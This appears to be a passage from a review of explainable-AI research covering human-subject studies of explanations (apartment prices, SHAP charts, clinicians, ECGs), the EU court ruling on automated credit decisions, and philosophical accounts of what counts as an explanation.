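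Suh and colleagues' manual reading is firmer evidence. Of the 237 papers that used terms related to human testing, 109 (46%) had not tested their method on anyone. Some claimed that the method was explainable by design. Others compared its output with existing human-written labels, which doesn't show that a reader understands the output. Suh and colleagues make an exception for explanations that help scientists discover a principle, because experts can check the principle itself.

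The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for. Some tests were only a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable, or a comparison with an obviously flawed alternative, and a method can pass such tests just because people like it.

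### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments are older but unusually well controlled. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The main comparisons used apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

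This design rules out unfaithful explanations, because the weights of a linear model are the model. Any difficulty people had with the weights was therefore in understanding or using them.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict ($u_m$), saw its actual prediction ($m$), and gave their own estimate of the price ($u_a$). If $a$ is the price at which the apartment sold, there are three separate errors:

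$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|,\qquad \text{deviation}=|m-u_a|,\qquad \text{prediction error}=|a-u_a|$$

Suppose someone expects the model to predict $1.0 million for an apartment, it predicts $1.2 million, they settle on their own estimate of $1.1 million, and the apartment sells for $0.9 million. Their simulation error is $200,000, their deviation is $100,000 and their prediction error is $200,000. Whether a small deviation is good or bad depends on whether the model is right, so deviation alone can't measure understanding.

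People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions than everyone else. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following it would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million to its predicted price. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For a less odd apartment, with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant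 difference in how closely the two groups followed the model.

Two further experiments suggest that people could catch the error but were too busy with the numbers to notice the bathrooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw any model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. The fourth added a note pointing out unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

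The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If $u_1$ is the estimate before the advice and $u_2$ the estimate after it, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $0.8 million, hears $1.2 million and ends at $1.0 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no meaningful difference between the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one.

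In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were more confident in its predictions than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. All of these results come from members of the public who used a linear model and were paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to check carefully.

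### Data scientists who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested data scientists on the SHAP software package and a tool that displays a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve per feature and is readable by design.

They first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Four faults were planted in its data:

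| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same information about education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |

That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Participants did better on two general questions that a careful person could answer without much help from a chart. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it.

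The participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the artificial peak at age 38 in the tool's output and admitted not knowing the reason for it, but decided that it made sense and took it for a fact about income rather than a fault. Another trusted SHAP partly because it was popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, asking what the score axis meant on a chart that explained one prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% were partly right, while 54.6% did not understand it at all. Most of the rest repeated the axis title. Many of those who misunderstood the axis mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

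Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for 97 of the participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanation and about as willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness.

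However, participants who were more confident in reading the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Participants with more experience of machine learning also tended to read the charts more accurately and to be more cautious about using the model.

People who used the GAM tool read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This favours readable models, but only for these two tools. The tools differed in both their charts and their underlying models, although the models were almost equally accurate.

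### Doctors who get wrong advice

Medicine is a harder test because trusting a bad model can make a doctor less accurate. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the medical news site MDedge, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

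In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline without AI when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. This gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The bias was visible in the explanations. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician needed only to recognize that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia and discount the prediction. Most evidently did not, much as in the apartment experiment, where the information was also on the screen.

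Other trials have found a benefit. In the study of 76 dermatologists mentioned earlier, diagnoses were more accurate with heatmaps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, but its participants received only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. In such a trial, any explanation that makes people agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, a doctor who always follows it will score 100% in the trial but only 80% in practice.

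A more informative trial would mix correct and incorrect advice and compare an explanation with a meaningless one of the same length. If the meaningless version improves decisions as much as the real one, the content of the explanation cannot be the reason. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a control of this kind, giving doctors an AI's insulin dose with explanations whose features and scores had been shuffled without their knowledge. But this part of the study covered only 10 cases, too few to conclude much about doctors in general.

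In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 such studies. They excluded 192 other papers after full-text review, 90 of them because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations.

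In several of the 51 studies, both opinions and performance improved when explanations used similar past cases or medical concepts. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions and on automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong) were less clear. This pattern is a reason to try cases and concepts first, but it isn't strong proof that they work better, because the studies differed in tasks, models and doctors. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they treated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

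### Why a heatmap shows where but not what

Part of the trouble with heatmaps lies in what they leave out. Even a perfectly faithful one would not settle whether the highlighted teeth in Longo and colleagues' portrait mattered for their whiteness or for the smile. Imagine two models, one of which looks for white teeth and the other for a smile, and a portrait with both. Here 1 means that a model says "young adult":

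| Portrait | Model that looks for white teeth | Model that looks for a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Mouth covered by a grey patch | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth closed | 0 | 0 |
| Smile kept, teeth made yellow | 0 | 1 |

A method that covers patches will correctly highlight the mouth for both models. Closing the mouth doesn't distinguish the models either, because it also hides the teeth, so only the last edit does. A heatmap has one number for each place, but several properties can share a place, so the viewer has to guess which of them the model used.

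Sometimes it is easy to guess what matters in a highlighted region. Longo and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. When the explanation highlights the watermark, anyone can see the fault, because nothing else at that spot could plausibly matter. They expect this to be much harder with a signal from several sensors or a biological sequence, where a person can't name what is at the highlighted position.

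The bone density case lies in between. A bright patch over a bone on an X-ray could mean that the model uses the bone's density, its shape or its position. To recognise the bias, a doctor has to think of density, connect it with old age, and suspect that the model has used age as a shortcut. A doctor who expects to find pneumonia may not make these connections.

Naming the property would help, and concept methods are designed to do this. But they can only name the concepts they include, so a doctor could easily read the dermatological decision tree described earlier without learning that the network used rulers. A user who suspects a specific property can do better by changing only that property and running the model again, as in the last row of the table.

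### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Short explanations are easier to read, but when a model is too complicated for any short description to be complete, someone has to decide what to leave out. The loan model from the first section is simple enough that "the lower of your two ratings sets your score" describes it completely.

Longo and colleagues describe the view that explainable AI often puts comprehensibility ahead of completeness and fidelity, and that this is generally acceptable for automated decisions unless someone urgently needs a comprehensive explanation. On this view, an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose, or "satisficing".

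The apartment models allow a rough test of this idea. Suppose an estate agent used the eight-feature model but explained its prices with the two-feature one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the ten ordinary test apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prices. For these, the explanation would always match the model, and people would find the two-feature version easier to predict. But the two models gave different prices for the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the explanation would fail on an unusual case, where people most need to know what the model is doing.

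A shortened list of scores can also look more complete than it is. Suppose debts add 5 points to an applicant's risk score, late payments add 4, savings subtract 3, and eight minor features add 0.5 each, for a total of 10. A notice that lists only debts and late payments omits 3 points in the applicant's favour and 4 points against. Because the omitted points nearly cancel, the listed scores add up to 9 and the notice seems almost complete.

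Nor does everyone lose equally, since shortening SHAP's list of features opened the gaps between groups that Balagopalan and colleagues found.

A counterfactual can be short and still true because it answers a narrower question than a full account of the decision would. Telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval is exact as long as nothing else changes. But someone who changes jobs to reach that income might be refused again because they have only just started the new job. Adding "with everything else as it is now" removes most of the risk of misleading the applicant in this way, and keeps the explanation short.

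There is therefore a good case for simplifying an explanation when it has one known use and someone has checked that the omissions don't affect that use. Simplifying is harder to justify when the reader is looking for faults, because the shorter version may well omit them. A lender could reasonably give applicants a short notice and keep the full calculation for an auditor. An auditor who received only the short notice would have to trust the lender's choice of what to leave out.

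### Would anyone notice an unstable explanation?

An applicant normally gets only one explanation, so even with careful reading they cannot tell whether a second run of SHAP would have listed different reasons, as often happened in Hwang and colleagues' tests.

Kaur and colleagues' survey suggests that data scientists are unlikely to notice when two nearly equal features swap places in an explanation, since they had about the same confidence in an explanation when its least important features were at the top. Even people who saw both versions might not know which to trust, because the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study mostly had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations.

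Reporting a range for each score, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, would reveal the instability. But it would also add numbers to a display that people already misread, and too many numbers were probably the problem in the apartment experiments. A reader who saw wide ranges for the German Credit applicant described earlier might also conclude that the model's decision was uncertain, when only the explanation was.

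A short statement in words seems more promising. For the loan applicant with scores of 0.103 and 0.097, the lender could leave out the ranking and write that both ratings mattered about equally. The note about unusual layouts helped in the apartment experiment, apparently because it directed attention to one thing, but this is only an analogy because the note concerned the apartment and not the reliability of an explanation. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving some people the ranking and others the written statement, then asking what they would do about the refusal. Asking which version they preferred would not be enough, because many people may like a clear ranking better.

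### What European law requires

The law sometimes requires explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit assessment.

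The court held that the person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

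That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bare chart of SHAP values would be hard to defend as intelligible to the public, since only 5.6% of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could say what the scores meant. This is an inference, because the ruling does not discuss SHAP or any other method. The ruling does not forbid simplification either, but an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" must be faithful as well as clear, so a company cannot give a simple and plausible account of a procedure it did not use.

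The duty applies only to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies don't have to give the customer their algorithm. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

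The court did not set a minimum fidelity score or require companies to test their explanations on customers. It also did not specify which change in the data an explanation should describe when several would have led to approval. A lender could truthfully tell one applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, and tell another in the same position that a smaller loan would have.

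## What counts as an explanation of an AI system

The European court asked for an explanation of the procedure that a company actually applied, but an applicant refused by a bank may instead want to know why the bank turned them down, how its model works, or whether the refusal was justified. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. In *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) propose a framework for distinguishing kinds of explanation and judging their quality.

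### The three parts of an explanation

In Cabitza and colleagues' framework, the explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, the explanantia (singular: explanans) are the pieces of information that explain it, and a relation links the two. They classify explanations by explanandum, but note that one could also classify them by the form of the explanantia or by the relation.

The terms come from the philosophy of science, and researchers had already applied them to AI. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) uses Overton's version, in which the explanandum and the explanans can each be data, an entity, a kind, a model or a theory. In its example, a dog called Ralph buries a bone. Ralph is an entity, dogs are a kind, and the GPS coordinates of the burial are data.

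The table below applies the three parts to the loan score, which is the lower of an applicant's two ratings. The example is not from Cabitza and colleagues. The applicant has ratings of 0.51 and 0.50, and the approval threshold is 0.51.

| Question | Explanandum | Explanantia | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse this application? | One output | The two ratings, the rule and the threshold | Together they produce the refusal |
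| How does the model work? | The whole function from ratings to decisions | The steps: take the lower rating, compare it with 0.51 | The steps make up the function |
| Was the refusal justified? | The claim that the bank was right to refuse | Repayment records of similar applicants, the accuracy of the ratings, lending law | They count for or against the claim |

Someone who knows everything in the first two rows still can't tell whether people with one weak rating repay less often. Conversely, if the bank later discovers that the applicant hid a large debt, that shows the refusal was wise but doesn't explain why the model refused.

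*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) similarly distinguishes causal explanations from justificatory ones, which give reasons why a decision is good. It counts appeals to permissions, obligations and prohibitions as a type of justification. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan by citing a law against lending to people with low ratings.

Legal debates often confuse justification with explanation. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, write that when laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation require reasons for automated decisions, they demand justification rather than explanation. The 2025 ruling on credit assessments makes that reading harder to defend, because it requires a description of the procedure applied, and a company could justify a refusal well without giving one.

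### Explaining the model or the world

A method can also explain the wrong thing. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists three things an explanation might be about: the model's prediction, the real quantity that the model tries to predict, and an element inside the model. In the warehouse example, giving credit to the empty crate is correct as an explanation of the prediction but misleading as an explanation of the real quantity.

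According to the same paper, disputes about how to sample features are often actually disputes about what is being explained. The choice between baseline and conditional SHAP is a simple example. Baseline SHAP suits questions about the model alone, while conditional SHAP suits questions about what a feature's value indicates about the likely output.

The explanantia, the things that do the explaining, need to be specified just as carefully. *Dear XAI Community* lists the model's inputs separately from the predictors, and the difference can matter in lending. Suppose a bank records an income of £30,000 for someone who earns £46,000, and refuses them a loan. The recorded figure explains the refusal, but the actual income may explain whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation that lists only "income" doesn't reveal that the two figures differ.

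The relation can be an association or a cause. The paper says users are usually interested in causes, meaning things that make a difference to the explanandum. An applicant seeking approval wants to know what causes it, since a feature merely associated with approval won't help them get it.

### Epistemological and psychological criteria

Cabitza and colleagues describe two complementary perspectives on the quality of an explanation. Epistemological criteria concern whether the explanation is a sound source of knowledge about what it explains, and psychological criteria concern how a reader interprets the explanation.

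Nauta and colleagues give a more detailed list of twelve quality properties. The table assigns each one to a family and to the terms used in earlier sections. These assignments are an interpretation, and a few properties could go in either family.

| Property | What it asks | Family | Term in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model does? | Epistemological | Fidelity |
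| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Epistemological | Fidelity, in part |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Epistemological | Stability |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Epistemological | Robustness |
| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this output from other outputs? | Epistemological | None |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated are the features it uses? | Psychological | Comprehensibility |
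| Compactness | How long is it? | Psychological | Comprehensibility |
| Composition | How does it present the information? | Psychological | Comprehensibility |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain it is? | Both | None |
| Context | Does it suit the reader and the task? | Psychological | Comprehensibility |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? | Psychological | Plausibility |
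| Controllability | Can the reader adjust it or ask for more? | Psychological | None |

Completeness here means coverage of the model's behaviour, while for integrated gradients it meant that the scores add up to the change in output.

An explanation is not necessarily better because it has more of the twelve properties on the list. A program that gives every applicant the same scores would be perfectly consistent and continuous, and its output would be compact. A correct explanation can even score poorly on coherence, as it would have for the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting".

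Comprehensibility covers several rows because a reader can fail to understand an explanation for different reasons. A list of 30 scores is too long, and shortening it fixes that, but even a single score for "ratio of revolving balance to limit" may be too technical.

### When readers cannot tell good explanations from bad

A study of cardiologists suggests that explanations can score very differently on the two families of criteria. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza and colleagues asked 44 cardiologists, 25 of them still in training, to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each ECG, the doctors saw a diagnosis and a short written explanation, which they believed came from an AI system. A cardiologist had actually prepared the explanations, and eight of the 20 were wrong or not fully relevant. The diagnoses shown to the doctors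 were right in 70% of cases.

The doctors rated each explanation for comprehensibility, utility and appropriateness. Appropriateness was supposed to combine relevance and correctness, so it should have been lower for the incorrect explanations. But the three ratings were strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.86), and Cabitza and colleagues averaged them into one quality score. This score hardly differed between correct and incorrect explanations (effect size 0.06, where 0 means no difference), and the difference was not statistically significant.

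Perceived quality did correlate with the doctors' trust in AI support at the end of the experiment (0.71). Doctors in training also rated the explanations higher than specialists did. An explanation can therefore get high ratings on a questionnaire, especially from less experienced readers, without being right. The study had only 20 cases, and the doctors knew that no patient could be harmed, so the exact figures may not apply in a hospital.

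In the experiment, one explanation for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation was that the ECG had no P waves and an irregular rhythm. This supports the diagnosis, but it can't describe how a model reached it, because the experiment didn't use one.

Cabitza and colleagues, drawing on their own framework, define an explanation as a "metaoutput", an output that describes, enriches or complements a system's main output. They accept that an explanation may be wrong, or may fail to make the main output any clearer, and still count as an explanation. They write that offering such explanations is more like painting a black box white than making it transparent.

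A practical advantage of this broad definition is that a company can't claim its false explanations are exempt from a rule about the quality of explanations. The constant scores, for example, count as an explanation and then fail on correctness. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the word "explanation" whether to believe what it describes.

Cabitza and colleagues favor systems that help people understand the case over systems that explain themselves. Such a system might estimate the probability that its advice is right, or show how the patient resembles earlier ones. In their framework, this changes the explanandum from the model's output to the patient's condition. A doctor may well prefer that, but an engineer looking for a fault in the model would learn much less from it.

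The framework is meant to support clear inventories, verification criteria and validation methods. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. For the loan, an inventory could list the questions that applicants, auditors and developers ask. Verification could check that the stated reason matches the calculation. Validation could test whether applicants who read the explanation find a change that gets them approved. The ECG study is a good argument for doing both, because relying on the doctors' ratings alone would have meant accepting explanations that should have been rejected.

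### Deriving an output from rules and facts

The three-part structure does not specify which relations are explanatory. Durán's *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* uses the same structure to separate scientific explanations of AI from other kinds, and stays neutral between philosophical theories of the explanatory relation.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, consider four theories of explanation. In the deductive-nomological theory, which dates from the 1940s, an explanation deduces an event from general laws and particular facts. In the inductive-statistical theory, the laws need only make the event likely. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the causes that led to the event, and a new mechanist explanation describes the parts that produce it and how they work together.

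They argue that complexity never makes something unexplainable on any of these theories. For the loan, a deduction is short:

$$\underbrace{\text{refuse if }\min(x_1,x_2)<0.51}_{\text{general rule}}\quad+\quad\underbrace{x_1=0.51,\;\;x_2=0.50}_{\text{particular facts}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{refuse}$$

For a neural network, the rule would list every weight and connection, and the facts would list every input value. The deduction might fill thousands of pages, but it would have the same form. Erasmus and colleagues do not claim that such an explanation would be good.

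Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their thesis is trivial if the explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that someone can always write down a true description of what produced the output. Páez gives several arguments of unequal strength.

A lender can verify the weights that produced an output by reading them from the finished model's file. One argument against this is that many different settings of the weights can be equally accurate, but that only means the training data can't single out one setting. The argument does apply to an applicant or an outside auditor who can only send queries to the model.

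Páez also objects that no class of inputs guarantees a correct decision. This seems irrelevant, since the task is to deduce the model's output, and one can deduce a wrong output as easily as a right one.

The objection about laws is harder to answer. Carl Hempel, the philosopher most associated with the deductive theory, held that a law has to be general and can't be a summary of particular facts. Páez points out that a trained network is a custom-made object, and that a list of its weights is a list of particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues could count the weights among the facts and use the rules of arithmetic as the laws. The deduction would then work, but its laws would be truths of mathematics rather than laws of nature.

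Buijsman accepts something close to this in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, arguing that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, so explanations of why certain inputs give a certain output are not causal. The lower of 0.51 and 0.50 is 0.50 for the same kind of reason that 7 is prime. This view fits the first row of the loan table well, but it fits questions about the bank's computers less well. If a faulty memory chip changed a rating, for example, the explanation would have to mention that physical cause.

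Even a perfect deduction answers only one of the applicant's questions. As Páez notes, the four theories explain individual events, so they can't explain a whole model. The nearest equivalent would be explaining a general law, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

Most philosophers of science have required the statements in an explanation to be true, a condition called factivity. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations of complex models must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, which nobody would then need. On this view, a surrogate model can never meet the factivity condition.

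Rudin's argument works against an explanation that tries to copy the model, but not against a counterfactual, which states a single fact about the model. A counterfactual is incomplete because it leaves out everything else about the model, but that doesn't make it false.

Surrogates contain falsehoods, and the usual defence compares them with idealised science. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that if the ideal gas law can give genuine explanations, then XAI methods can too. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but physicists know the law works well at low pressure and poorly when the gas is close to turning into liquid.

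The loan model can test the comparison. Suppose the bank explains its score as the average of the two ratings. The error is

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-\min(x_1,x_2)=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

For the applicant with 0.51 and 0.50, the average is 0.505, which is only 0.005 too high and leads to the same refusal. For someone with 0.90 and 0.10, it is 0.40 too high. Like the gas law, the average is accurate under certain conditions, and the bank could state them.

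But even inside that region, where the average is close enough for predicting this applicant's score, it is useless for working out what they should change. It implies that raising the first rating from 0.51 to 0.53 would bring the score to 0.515 and get the loan approved, but the real score would stay at 0.50. The gas law passes a stricter test, because it also predicts what happens when someone heats the gas.

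An idealisation can therefore count as an explanation if it is right about the changes the reader cares about and the reader knows where it fails. Most surrogates do not state where they fail. LIME's user sets the width of the neighbourhood in which the surrogate is fitted to the model, but that width does not show where the fit is accurate.

Some accounts use a weaker truth condition. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), which reviews theories of explanation for use in feedback to students, lists the rule that "radically false statements" can't be part of a causal explanation. The average would probably pass this test, but a made-up reason would not. The rule has no threshold for "radically false", and the loan case suggests that no single threshold would work, because the same error of 0.005 is harmless for one purpose and decisive for another.

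### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez argues instead that if methods such as LIME fail the truth condition, and so can't explain in the traditional sense, the field should stop using the word "explain" and aim for "understandable AI". A surrogate then only has to be "true enough", and a person counts as understanding the system if they use it successfully.

This lets researchers measure success. An applicant who reads an explanation has understood enough if they then raise the second rating, but not if they work on the first. The test is the same whichever method produced the explanation.

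A definition based on success has to say which task matters. In the tax example, an applicant who wrongly believes that the model uses tax instead of income will predict every decision correctly until the tax rate changes. People in the apartment experiments could predict a model well and still miss its mistakes.

An explanation can be false and still work for a single task, but one that works for a wide range of tasks and changes, including ones nobody planned for, will generally have to be true of the model, or nearly so.

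### Contrasts and conversations

Psychologists and philosophers of science often begin with different ideas of what an explanation is. According to *iLLuMinaTE*, some theories treat an explanation as a product, the answer to a why-question, while others treat it as a process. The paper follows Tim Miller, whose survey of the social sciences has influenced much of XAI, in dividing these processes into causal, cognitive and social ones. In a social process, an explainer transfers knowledge to another person.

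Miller also holds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. *Explanatory pragmatism* gives the example of someone who closes a window. "Why did you close *the window*?" calls for a comparison with closing something else, such as the door, while "Why did you *close* the window?" calls for a comparison with leaving it open.

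The refused applicant's question has the same ambiguity:

| Contrast | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why a refusal rather than an approval? | The second rating was 0.01 too low |
| Why a score of 0.50 rather than 0.60? | Both ratings were below 0.60 |
| Why me and not my neighbour, who has 0.51 and 0.70? | Your second rating is lower |
| Why me and not my cousin, who has 0.80 and 0.50? | There is no difference, because the bank refused your cousin too |

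All four answers are true, and the last one corrects a mistake in the question. SHAP also contrasts each prediction with the average prediction, but few applicants would think to ask why their score differs from the average. This may be one reason people misread SHAP scores.

An explainer can find out which contrast a person has in mind by talking with them, but not by giving them a list of numbers. *3Es for AI* reports that Walton treats explanation as argument within a dialogue, and that Kirsch asks "explain to whom?". On a view like this, the bank has not finished explaining when it sends the letter, because the applicant may need to ask something else.

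On the social view, an explanation can satisfy both sides and still mislead. In the ECG study, false explanations were as well received as true ones. Miller's version, as *iLLuMinaTE* reports it, offers some protection because it requires an explanation to transfer knowledge, and nobody can know something that is false, so a convincing falsehood doesn't qualify. A causal account has the opposite weakness, because it can accept explanations that people may not find illuminating. *iLLuMinaTE* quotes Miller's observation that explanations which meet the philosophers' criteria vary greatly in this respect.

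### Whether a model has reasons

A loan officer who refuses an application because of missed payments takes those payments to count against lending. Philosophers call the missed payments the officer's motivating reason. People often talk about XAI as if it revealed a model's reasons in this sense, and Zerilli has defended that view, as have Baum and colleagues. Graff rejects it in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*.

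Graff considers two families of theories about reasons. In the first, reasons depend on causes or dispositions inside the decision-maker, which must support attitudes about what speaks for or against an action. It is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could support such attitudes. The loan model compares two numbers, and nothing in it treats a low number as bad.

On theories of the second family, giving a reason for a decision means interpreting it so that it makes sense and appears in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff argues that this doesn't fit XAI either. A SHAP score can show that a missed payment raised an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but the model has no point of view from which the missed payment counted against the loan.

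The argument does not affect the bank's own reasons. The bank may have chosen the lower rating because it believes that one weakness is enough to make a loan risky, which is a reason in the full sense. When a model learned its rule from data, the link between the bank's reasons and the rule is weaker. The bank has reasons for using the model, such as its accuracy, but perhaps nobody at the bank decided that a particular feature should count against an applicant.

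Everyday wording hides the difference between a cause and a reason. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* examines whether the outputs of XAI methods are the right kind of explanation for a decision, focusing on how a designer would read an output to a user. One of its examples is "your loan was rejected because your income is too low". "Because" could introduce either a cause or a reason, and "too low" sounds like someone's judgement. If the sentence came from a SHAP score, a more accurate version would be "your recorded income lowered your score compared with the average applicant". This is less satisfying to read, but it doesn't suggest that anyone considered the applicant's income and judged it inadequate.

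Applicants who want to know whether the refusal was justified need the bank's reasons. An explanation of the model can still be useful evidence, for example by showing that the score depended on race, but the bank has to argue for or against using such a model.

### Several explanations of one decision

Explanatory pluralism is the view that different kinds of explanation can be right for the same thing. *Explanatory pragmatism* illustrates this with the question of why a cheetah can run at up to 120 km/h. A physiologist can point to its muscles, an ecologist to the speed of its prey, and an evolutionary biologist to the history of its ancestors, without offering rival explanations.

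Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that each type of explanation of an AI system has its own standards. Diagnostic-explanations expose a model's inner workings, and Explication-explanations make its output understandable. Other types support stable generalisations about the model. A circuit diagram of a network could be an excellent Diagnostic-explanation but a very poor Explication-explanation, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether the public can understand it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) likewise argues that different purposes call for different types of explanation in explainable AI, as in science.

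Pluralism fits the loan case better than any single account, because each account would give only one of the three parties the explanation they need. An auditor needs the deduction to check the bank's calculation, the applicant needs the contrast with approval to change the outcome, and a court needs the bank's policy to judge whether the refusal was fair.

Pluralism allows several questions but only one answer to each, so it does not let just anything count as an explanation. Once someone has fixed the explanandum, the contrast and the relation, an explanation can be wrong. For example, on every account considered here, "Your first rating was too low" is a wrong answer to why the bank refused this applicant rather than approving them.

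A more serious problem is that the bank usually chooses which question to answer. An applicant who suspects discrimination may ask whether the refusal was justified and receive a counterfactual about income. The counterfactual can be true, stable and easy to read, and the applicant may not notice that it answers a different question.

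## The case for conceptual foundations, and the case against

A bank can answer the wrong question without anyone noticing, because nothing makes it state which question its explanation answers. Papers that propose new explanation methods often leave this out too. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, think this helps to explain why so many methods have had so little influence on how people work. Their argument has four steps:

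1. Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, or of qualities such as fidelity.
2. Without definitions, nobody can properly test a claim about a method or compare it with its rivals.
3. Methods therefore multiply without measurable progress.
4. So conceptual work should come before new methods.

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold a mild version of step 4. They criticize methods that are presented as helpful with no account of whom they help or how. They do not ask for a pause in developing methods, and they accept that a project can start from a practical need instead of a definition. They also exempt research on models' inner workings that aims only at scientific understanding.

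Others have made the same complaint for years. Lipton found the term "interpretability" slippery and ill-defined (cited in Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, 2024). In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim called for a rigorous science of interpretability and sorted its tests by how much they involve people: experts doing the real task, laypeople doing a simpler one, or nobody. Moshkovitz and colleagues think such calls had little effect because researchers' goals, tests and intended uses still don't match.

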